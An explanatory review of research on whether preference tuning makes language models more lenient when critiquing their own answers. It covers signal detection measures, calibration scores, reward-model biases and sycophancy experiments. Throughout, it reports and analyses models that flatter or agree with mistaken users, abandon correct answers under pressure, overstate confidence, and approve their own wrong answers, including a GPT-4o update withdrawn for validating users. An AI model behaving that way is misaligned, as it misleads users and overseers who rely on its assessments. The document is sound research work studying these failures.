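# Whether preference tuning makes language models' self-critique more approving

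## What would it mean for self-critique to be more approving?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Part of that training uses judgements by people, or by other models in their place, about which of two answers is better. These judgements may favour answers that sound confident and agreeable.

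Self-critique is a model's assessment of an answer it has already given, which can be a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or written comments. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) describes automated pipelines in which one model checks a piece of work and the same model or another repairs it. If preference tuning makes a model more approving of its own answers, such pipelines will pass errors they should catch. But "more approving" can mean several things, and chat models have usually had other kinds of training too.

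### How developers train a chat model

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous collection of text (web pages, textbooks, academic papers, code), adjusting it until it gives high probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The result, called a base model, continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model might follow it with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a model with assistant training replies that the capital is Paris.

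Assistant training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but on example conversations, and only the tokens in the assistant's response count towards the training loss. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position* that these responses are meant to show the instruction carried out successfully, whereas pretraining text mixes good and bad answers.

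Preference tuning uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to score answers in line with those labels, then has the chat model generate many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

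In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, the reward depends on whether the model's output passes an objective check, not on anyone's preference. For example, a sum can be compared with the known answer, and code can be run against tests.

This order is only a default. *Tulu 3* (2024) traces how open recipes grew from SFT alone to several stages. By Lambert's figures, its own recipe used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand prompts with checkable rewards. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a small round of SFT, a long run of RL with checkable rewards, a second round of SFT and finally RL on a mixture of checkable and preference rewards. Some developers now train several specialist models and distil them into one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, starts its preference stage from a model already trained as a search agent.

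A study that compares a "base" model with its "instruct" or "chat" version measures the combined effect of all the training stages between them. If the instruct version approves more of its own answers, preference tuning could be the reason, but so could supervised fine-tuning (SFT), since a model that imitates thousands of confident, successful answers may pick up the confidence. Closed commercial models can't be used to separate these effects, because outsiders have no base version to compare them with, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. Separating them requires a model family whose developer has released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides one, with checkpoints for the base model and for SFT, DPO and RL with checkable rewards.

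The distinction has mattered on a related task, detecting AI-written text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The tuned versions were on average worse at telling the two apart. In the two model families with checkpoints from each training stage, the change appeared during SFT, before the models had seen any preference data.

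### The chat format

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Special markers open and close each turn and label it as system (standing instructions), user or assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Apart from the wording, only these markers distinguish the assistant's words from the user's.

A researcher can therefore put any text into the assistant's turn. Here, a model's "own turn" means any text marked as the assistant's, whoever wrote it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) uses this to run a test that keeps the text identical and changes only the role label. Such tests can reveal a self-correction blind spot, where a model fails to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's.

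The chat format also complicates the comparison with base models, whose training data may not have included these markers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) addresses this with three conditions: the base model on plain text, the tuned model on the same plain text, and the tuned model in its chat format. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the training, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the format. The design does not separate the effects of different parts of the training.

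### Four things a study can measure

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer being right. Researchers measure it in three ways, which can give different results. They calculate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model whether the answer is true and take the probability of the token "true", or ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".

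Error detection is a model's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, which is separate from how often it objects.

A written critique is harsher when it lists more faults, makes them sound more serious, or surrounds them with less praise. A gentle critique can still identify a fatal flaw. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, so a softer tone is among its least surprising possible effects. That change alone is weak evidence that the underlying judgement has softened.

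Revision is the next step, in which the model keeps or changes its answer. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits this into two rates, one for keeping right answers and one for fixing wrong ones. In its experiments, some chat models rarely changed their answers, while others often did, even when their first answers were right. Capitulation is when a model drops an answer because the user objects without offering new evidence. It also shows up as revision, though it may have little to do with self-critique.

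The four can diverge within a single model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer about 7,200 trivia questions, judge each answer right or wrong, and then answer again. When its first answer was wrong, the model changed it 97% of the time if it had judged the answer wrong, and 27% of the time if it had judged the answer right. A study that counted only revisions would count the changes in the second group as signs of doubt, even though the model had judged those answers right.

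### Lenient, or just worse at finding errors?

Three imaginary models each review 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers that a model flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate F is the share of right answers that it flags as wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
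| B | 50 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| C | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people picking out faint signals. The theory supposes that every answer gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of error. The evidence varies from answer to answer along a bell curve, and the curve for wrong answers sits higher than the curve for right ones. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

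d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with z(0.5) equal to 0. For model A, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.37 and c is 0.16. A higher c means that the model objects only on stronger evidence, so c measures leniency here.

B and C both catch 20 fewer errors than A, but for different reasons. B separates wrong answers from right ones about as well as A does but objects less often, so it has fewer hits and fewer false alarms. C is about as strict as A and raises the same number of objections (90), but more of them are to correct answers. If we knew only that a tuned model caught 50 errors and its base model caught 70, we could not tell whether it had become like B or like C. Better training data might help C, but B can already tell wrong answers from right ones and needs a different threshold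 for objecting.

Counting approvals does not settle the question either, because the count depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If model A had 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, it would raise 60 objections instead of 90, with no change in how often it objects to a right answer or to a wrong one. Some rise in self-approval is therefore warranted, since tuned models often answer more accurately than their base models. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B went from 63% to 69% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

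Real models can be far from strict. In the trivia experiment, Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion of 1.34 on the lenient side, which they write as −1.34 because they count approval of a right answer as the hit. Gemma was therefore twice as lenient as the imaginary B, and better at detection than A.

Becoming more lenient can improve a checker that objects too much. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave models worked maths solutions that human annotators had found correct, so any objection counted as a false alarm. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points when the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of another solution. To see whether the models had become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, they also tested them on faulty solutions. The threshold for objecting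 had moved, with no detectable change in d′, the measure of that ability, although the test was only half as sensitive to a change in d′ as to a change in threshold. They then read 50 of the false alarms by hand and judged 82% plainly mistaken.

The method has weaknesses that affect comparisons between base and tuned models. The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the probability of a model's answer as the evidence and found unequal widths in all three models tested, more so in the two instruct models than in the one base model. With unequal widths, changing only the threshold also changes the computed d′, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight. The criterion also reflects response habits unrelated to judgement. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models yes-or-no questions about whether an action was wise, then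 reversed the wording so that "no" meant what "yes" had meant. For four of the models, most of the apparent caution was a bias toward the word "No". A tuned model with a bias toward "Yes, that's correct" would look lenient for a similar reason, and a study that never reverses its question can't rule this out.

### Scores for stated confidence

When a model gives a degree of confidence in place of a verdict, researchers mostly report three scores.

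AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC measures detection and is unaffected by leniency. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, A and B would both score 0.83, and C would score 0.57.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with results. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n in each bin out of N overall:

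ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. ECE also ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score. To tell whether a rise in ECE reflects more self-approval, one has to check the direction of the gap.

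The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. The model that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.16, while one that gave 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a change in it could come from either.

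In the Gemma experiment, stated confidence and the probabilities of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. But stated confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.13 compared with 0.20.

### Why base models are hard to test

A base model asked to criticise its answer may produce no criticism. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that base models tend to respond to an instruction in other ways, such as repeating the question or making up further ones. Researchers avoid this by presenting the task as a document to continue. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives base models a plain transcript with speaker labels and no instruction, and the model writes the next line. Another way is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. This helps a fair amount, but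 in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), several base models given one such prompt still lagged behind their tuned counterparts in most cases.

If the prompt includes sample critiques, the base model will probably copy their tone and their proportion of objections. Giving the tuned model the same prompt may not correct for this. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts were AI-written, base models shifted their answers less than that share warranted, and most tuned models shifted theirs more. A hint about how many answers are wrong, such as the proportion of objections in the samples, could therefore affect the two kinds of model by different amounts.

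Chan and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a base model may not have been attempting a right answer when it gives a wrong one, because it produces likely text, and likely text includes mistakes. Textbooks, for example, deliberately print wrong answers and then explain the mistake, and they found passages of this kind in a public pretraining collection. The same problem affects critiques. When ordinary writing gives an answer and then asks whether it is correct, it quite often goes on to say that it isn't, so a base model's severity could reflect that pattern. I would not take this as a reason to give up on base models, but it does favour metrics such as d′ and AUROC, which measure how well objections distinguish wrong answers from right ones, over a bare count of objections.

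A base model may also have picked up assistant-like behavior before any preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare it for the training that followed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models may have trained on other models' output. Text from chat assistants reflects how they respond, so training on it would shrink any measured gap between base and tuned models.

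### Whose answers should the model judge?

The obvious test is on-policy, meaning that each model judges answers it generated itself. This is the situation people care about, and the only one that is self-critique in the full sense. Its weakness is that the base and tuned models review different answers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen3 base models did slightly better than the instruct versions on one small grammatical task and much worse on another that involved arithmetic, so the two kinds of model will make mistakes on different questions, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

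In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check steps in difficult maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors when the solutions were its own. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the reason may be that Gemini's mistakes were hard to spot, not that it favoured its own work. All three verifiers caught the largest share of errors in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model. Similarly, a base model that makes cruder mistakes than its tuned version would look like the better self-critic because its errors would be easier to catch.

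An off-policy test removes this difficulty by giving both models the same answers from another source, placed in the model's own turn if necessary, so any difference comes from how they judge. But the test is less realistic. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers have a model plant errors, the errors tend to be simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Even well-made substitutes are easier for a model to fault than its own mistakes, because its own mistakes are the answers it found most likely. When Kumaran and colleagues swapped in wrong answers that Gemma had not produced, its d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.57 for the most plausible ones, and its leniency fell from 1.34 to 0.78.

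Tuned models also process text from other sources differently from their own, even when it is labelled as theirs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its predictions while it reads a response. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B was markedly more certain when reading its own responses than when reading those of four other models, while the base version showed almost no such difference. G. and Lindsey warn that a model's behaviour after inserted text is not its natural behaviour. This complicates comparisons of base and tuned models, because the insertion disturbs the tuned model but leaves the base model largely unaffected. If a tuned model is lenient only toward text it actually wrote, a test with planted answers will miss some of that leniency.

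## Why might preference tuning have this effect?

The argument that preference tuning makes self-critique more approving has three steps. First, people who compare answers, and the reward models trained on their choices, favour answers that sound confident or agree with the user. Second, training makes the model more likely to produce such answers. Third, this tendency carries over when the model assesses its own work, so it finds less fault than it otherwise would. Several groups have found the bias in raters and reward models. The evidence that training passes the bias on to the model is more mixed, and few experiments directly test whether it carries over to self-assessment.

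### The bias in raters and reward models

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated confidence alone changes how reward models rate answers. The researchers made two copies of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence score out of 10 to each copy. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10, the other a random score from 0 to 3. A good reward model should favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, but the models tested consistently favoured the confident copy in both cases. When the preferred answer had a low confidence score and the rejected answer a high one, the models rated the rejected answer higher far more often than they had without the scores. The bias was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction explaining the scale, so its size depends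 partly on the set-up.

Ordinary hedging also tends to lower an answer's score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models. When the right answer carried the hedge, the models ranked it above a wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. A wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without one, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the five models preferred the hedged version only 2% to 38% of the time. One of them did favour hedged wrong answers on another test set. Reward models can also take some account of whether confidence is deserved. When each model chose between low, medium and high confidence for an answer, the correlation between its choice and the answer's correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35.

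Reward models probably learn some of this from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets used for RLHF and found that human raters are biased against uncertain language.

The evidence on agreement comes mainly from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and assertiveness. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer the human rater had preferred. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the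 strongest features, though assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so the data rewarded both truthfulness and agreement with the user.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and scored competing replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary training, because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the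 explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

More recent reward models show the same weakness. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

### How a reward changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. For a prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π(y|x) of the possible answers y that maximise

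E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the model's answers, r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. The solution is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula for r and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is π = π\*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on this result, though their β is the inverse of the one here.

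Suppose the model can either admit an error or not, and each option has a fixed reward. The odds of an admission after tuning are the odds before tuning times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for admitting minus the reward for not admitting. If the probability of an admission starts at 50%, Δ is −1 and β is 0.5, the odds fall from 1 to exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the probability falls to 0.135/1.135, or about 12%.

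In the standard Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, a reward gap of 1 point means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the largest effect of a single feature was about 56% against 44%, a gap of 0.24 points. With β at 0.5, that gap would lower admissions from 50% to 38%. With β at 0.1, it would lower them to 8%. A weak penalty can therefore turn a mild bias in the raters into a strong one in the model.

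At the penalty weights Leng and colleagues used in training, 0.01 and 0.05, the formula predicts almost no admissions. But the formula describes the result of unlimited training, which real runs don't reach, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Even the direction can be hard to predict when admissions vary in quality. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a lower average. They also show that behaviour changes little when the starting model nearly always does the same thing.

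Preference tuning does not have to make a model lenient, because the reward for an admission can depend on whether the admission is correct. The table shows the effect of three different rewards on the imaginary model A from the previous section, with β set to 0.5 and the model's flag rates treated as probabilities for each answer.

| Reward for flagging an answer, compared with approving it | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
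| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| −1 always | 24% | 3% | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| +1 if the answer is wrong, −1 if it is right | 95% | 3% | 3.44 | 0.12 |
| +0.5 if the answer is wrong, −1.5 if it is right | 86% | 1% | 3.35 | 0.58 |

A flat penalty makes the model much more lenient but leaves its ability to detect errors roughly unchanged. (d′ falls slightly because the formula shifts odds, while d′ assumes bell curves.) A reward for correct verdicts greatly improves detection and hardly moves the threshold. The last row combines that reward with a flat penalty of half a point, which is perhaps closest to raters who value truth but dislike admissions of error. The model then catches more errors than before, even though its threshold is more lenient. Someone who counted only the errors caught would conclude that tuning had made this model a harsher critic.

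The improvements in detection are upper limits, because the formula treats every answer separately, as if the model could always distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. A real model can respond to the reward only as far as it can make that distinction.

### Does training pass the bias on?

The clearest causal evidence comes from two training runs that differ only in the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In both runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a version they had trained further to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

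They then tested the models on six sets of questions, which the models answered directly before giving a confidence score. For both Llama and Mistral, training with the corrected reward model lowered calibration error on all six sets. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama's calibration error was 0.40 instead of 0.55. So the reward model's bias affects the trained model's stated confidence. The corrected reward is also a practical example of a reward that depends on answer quality, and it improved detection a little. Llama's AUROC was higher on five of the six sets, but it never exceeded 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

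Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test for agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several replies from an SFT model and kept the one that scored highest, so larger samples meant stronger selection for reward. Larger samples led to more endorsement on prompts where the reward favoured it, and to less on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO also endorsed users' mistakes more often than the SFT version.

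The results from Claude 2 are more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, it increasingly praised arguments the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often and agreed less often with users' suggested answers. The reward model's overall preference for agreement therefore doesn't determine whether any particular behaviour becomes more common.

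Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes this effect in a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using several rewards, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward outweighed the others, and the model began to validate nearly anything users told it. Offline tests had looked good and trial users had preferred the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

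### From answers to self-assessment

These experiments mostly concern how a model answers a user, and answering confidently doesn't necessarily make a model approve of its earlier answers. "That was wrong, the answer is 12" is as confident as "Yes, that's correct". A reward model that penalizes hedging might not penalize a blunt self-correction. Fein and colleagues measured penalties for expressions of doubt but did not test how the reward models score a plain admission of error.

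Stated confidence is closer to self-critique, since it is a simple form of self-assessment. But in the runs with the corrected and uncorrected reward models, the training prompts asked for confidence, so the reward could shape the confidence scores directly. Any change in those scores did not need to generalize from training on other kinds of answers.

Leng and colleagues also trained both models with ordinary PPO, without prompts that asked for confidence. They say calibration was worse than after SFT, but their figures are mixed. For Mistral with direct answers, calibration error rose on five of the six sets, by 0.017 at most. For Llama, it fell on four sets with direct answers and on five when the model reasoned step by step.

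On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, adding accuracy and calibration error gives its average confidence, which was about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. This suggests that the SFT model was already almost certain of its answers, so preference tuning had little room to add confidence, and calibration error fell almost entirely because accuracy improved.

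Other tests compare how a model judges the same answer when it appears in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn, which is what a carry-over would produce. But these models had been through several training stages, so the result doesn't show that preference tuning was the cause.

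### Rival accounts

Training on example answers (SFT) could produce the same leniency before any preference tuning. Writers of these answers normally remove false starts, so the answers seldom show the assistant correcting itself. A model trained on them would learn that text in the assistant's turn is right, even if nobody rewarded confidence. If so, the leniency should appear during SFT, be strongest in the model's own turn, and increase little with preference tuning. Llama's near-total confidence before PPO fits this well, as does Sharma and colleagues' observation that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. A later section covers how rare corrections are in the training data.

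The leniency could also come from pretraining. Authors seldom contradict themselves within a document, so a model that predicts text well should tend to agree with what it has already written. The model also reviews its answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so a misconception that caused an error can make the error look right. If this explanation is correct, base models should already be lenient and later training stages should change little. It fits errors that a model passes over without comment better than it fits answers to a direct question, where pretraining text often leads the model towards "no".

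Preference-tuned models may be more confident because their answers are better. Preference tuning can improve more than style, and Lambert notes that the DPO stage of the open Tülu 3 recipe improved maths and coding over the SFT version. If better answers are the whole explanation, self-approval should rise in step with accuracy at every stage, calibration should not get worse, and the model's threshold for objecting should not change when it judges a fixed set of answers. The Llama results at the preference stage largely fit this pattern. Over post-training as a whole, though, accuracy gains are too small to explain the rise in confidence. Across six models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1.

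The remaining explanation is that preference tuning teaches models to agree with the user, rather than to favour their own answers. If so, self-critique should hardly change when a user asks neutrally whether an answer is right, since the user has given no opinion to agree with, but models should retract too many answers when a user expresses doubt. When Sharma and colleagues replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4, the most resistant of the five assistants they tested, did so on 42%. Many of the original answers had been correct. Reward models may encourage these retractions. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement with a mistaken user slightly more often after an "Are you sure?" challenge than after a suggested answer.

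Confidence and agreeableness both push a model to approve of its own work when the user seems satisfied, but when the user objects, confidence pushes it to defend the work and agreeableness pushes it to back down. This complicates the original hypothesis, which treats the two as parts of one bias. A model that retracts correct answers under pressure could still be too lenient when nobody questions its work, so an experiment has to vary what the user appears to think.

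| Account | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters reward confidence | Little leniency | Little change | Leniency rises, even under neutral questions |
| Example answers lack corrections | Little leniency | Leniency rises, mainly in the model's own turn | Little further change |
| Text stays consistent | Already lenient | Little change | Little change |
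| Answers improve | Approval matches accuracy | Approval rises with accuracy, threshold stays put | Approval rises with accuracy, threshold stays put |
| Raters reward agreement with the user | Little deference | Some deference if the examples show it | Too many retractions when the user doubts, little change under neutral questions |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and training stages are not always independent. If a developer takes SFT examples from an existing chat model, those examples can pass on habits that the model acquired through its own preference tuning. A rise in leniency during SFT would then count against preference tuning as the immediate cause, but raters' preferences could still be the original cause.

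## Are tuned models more confident in their own answers than base models?

Tuned models are generally more confident in their own answers than base models are. They assign their answers higher probabilities, state higher confidence in them, and are confidently wrong more often. But few of the experiments isolate the effect of preference tuning, and the experiments don't establish whether tuned models are more confident in an answer because it is their own.

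### Early tests

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a test that later studies have reused. A base model answers a question, then reads the question again with one of its answers and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, story completion and Python programming. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

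Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 worked examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. So a base model can assess its own answers if the prompt shows it how. However, models of every size were better at telling right from wrong among smaller models' answers than among their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to the boundary between what it would call true and false, or that the model is overconfident about them. Base models may therefore be somewhat overconfident in their own answers before any tuning.

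They made only a brief check of a model trained with RLHF, and ran none of the self-evaluation tests on it. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated on three sets of questions. They then adjusted its temperature, a setting T that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities p:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 2.5, a model that would otherwise give two options probabilities of 97% and 3% gives them 80% and 20%. This adjustment alone largely fixed the calibration on all three sets. Changing the temperature doesn't change which option is most probable, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the differences in probability between answers more than it changed their ranking.

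The formula in the previous section shows one way tuning could make a model more confident in its own answers. Raising the starting model's probabilities to the power 2.5 corresponds to a reward of 1.5β log π₀(y|x), which is higher for answers that were already more probable. Such a reward can arise even if raters don't respond to confident wording. If the model's most probable answer is usually right, rewarding right answers also rewards the most probable ones, and tuning makes those answers more probable even on questions where they are wrong.

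OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a similar comparison for a commercial model. On part of MMLU, the probability that the pretrained GPT-4 gave an option closely matched how often the option was right. Post-training worsened the match, raising calibration error from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI did not break down the increase by training stage. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so a change in accuracy is unlikely to explain the worse calibration.

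### Training or chat format?

According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, researchers before 2026 had tested the calibration of tuned models only in the chat format. The format itself could have affected the results, since a chat model that is about to write "Certainly" assigns odd probabilities to the answer letters. To separate the effect of the format from that of tuning, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of models on MMLU under the three conditions described earlier. They used the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option.

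| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned in chat format | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned on plain text | Calibration error, tuned in chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
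| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration got worse in every pair of base and tuned models. On average, tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. Gemma 3 4B was about average among the base models but by far the worst calibrated after tuning, while Llama 3.1 70B changed little. In each family, the larger model's total increase was at most about half the smaller model's.

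These errors cover all four options, not only the one the model would choose. If the four probabilities add up to 1, they average 25%, which is also the share of options that are right, so a model can't be overconfident on average in this test. The error measures exaggeration, which means too much probability on the options the model favours and too little on the rest. Kadavath and colleagues largely removed this kind of error by changing the temperature.

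Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly for their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and recorded confidence as P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average calibration error of the six models. The last row is from a further experiment in which the answer appears in the user's message.

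| Condition | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain text | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned model, chat format, answer in its own turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned model, chat format, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

On plain text, the tuned version had a higher error than the base version in all 18 comparisons (six models, three methods). The chat format had a less consistent effect. With P(True), it worsened calibration for three models and improved it for the other three.

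Here the errors do reflect overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to about 100%. When the answers appeared in the tuned model's own turn, its confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

Base models were also poor at stating their confidence as a percentage, with an average error of 0.39. Their reputation for good calibration is based on the probabilities they assign to options or to the word "true", and doesn't extend to the confidence they state in words. A comparison that uses only stated percentages therefore starts from a base model that is already poorly calibrated.

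All these tests supply the answers, but *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured models' confidence in answers they had written themselves. Five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, answered 22,267 factual questions. The paper defines confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% made up 0.2% to 0.5% of the base models' answers and 2.5% to 9.3% of the tuned models', an increase of 10 to 35 times.

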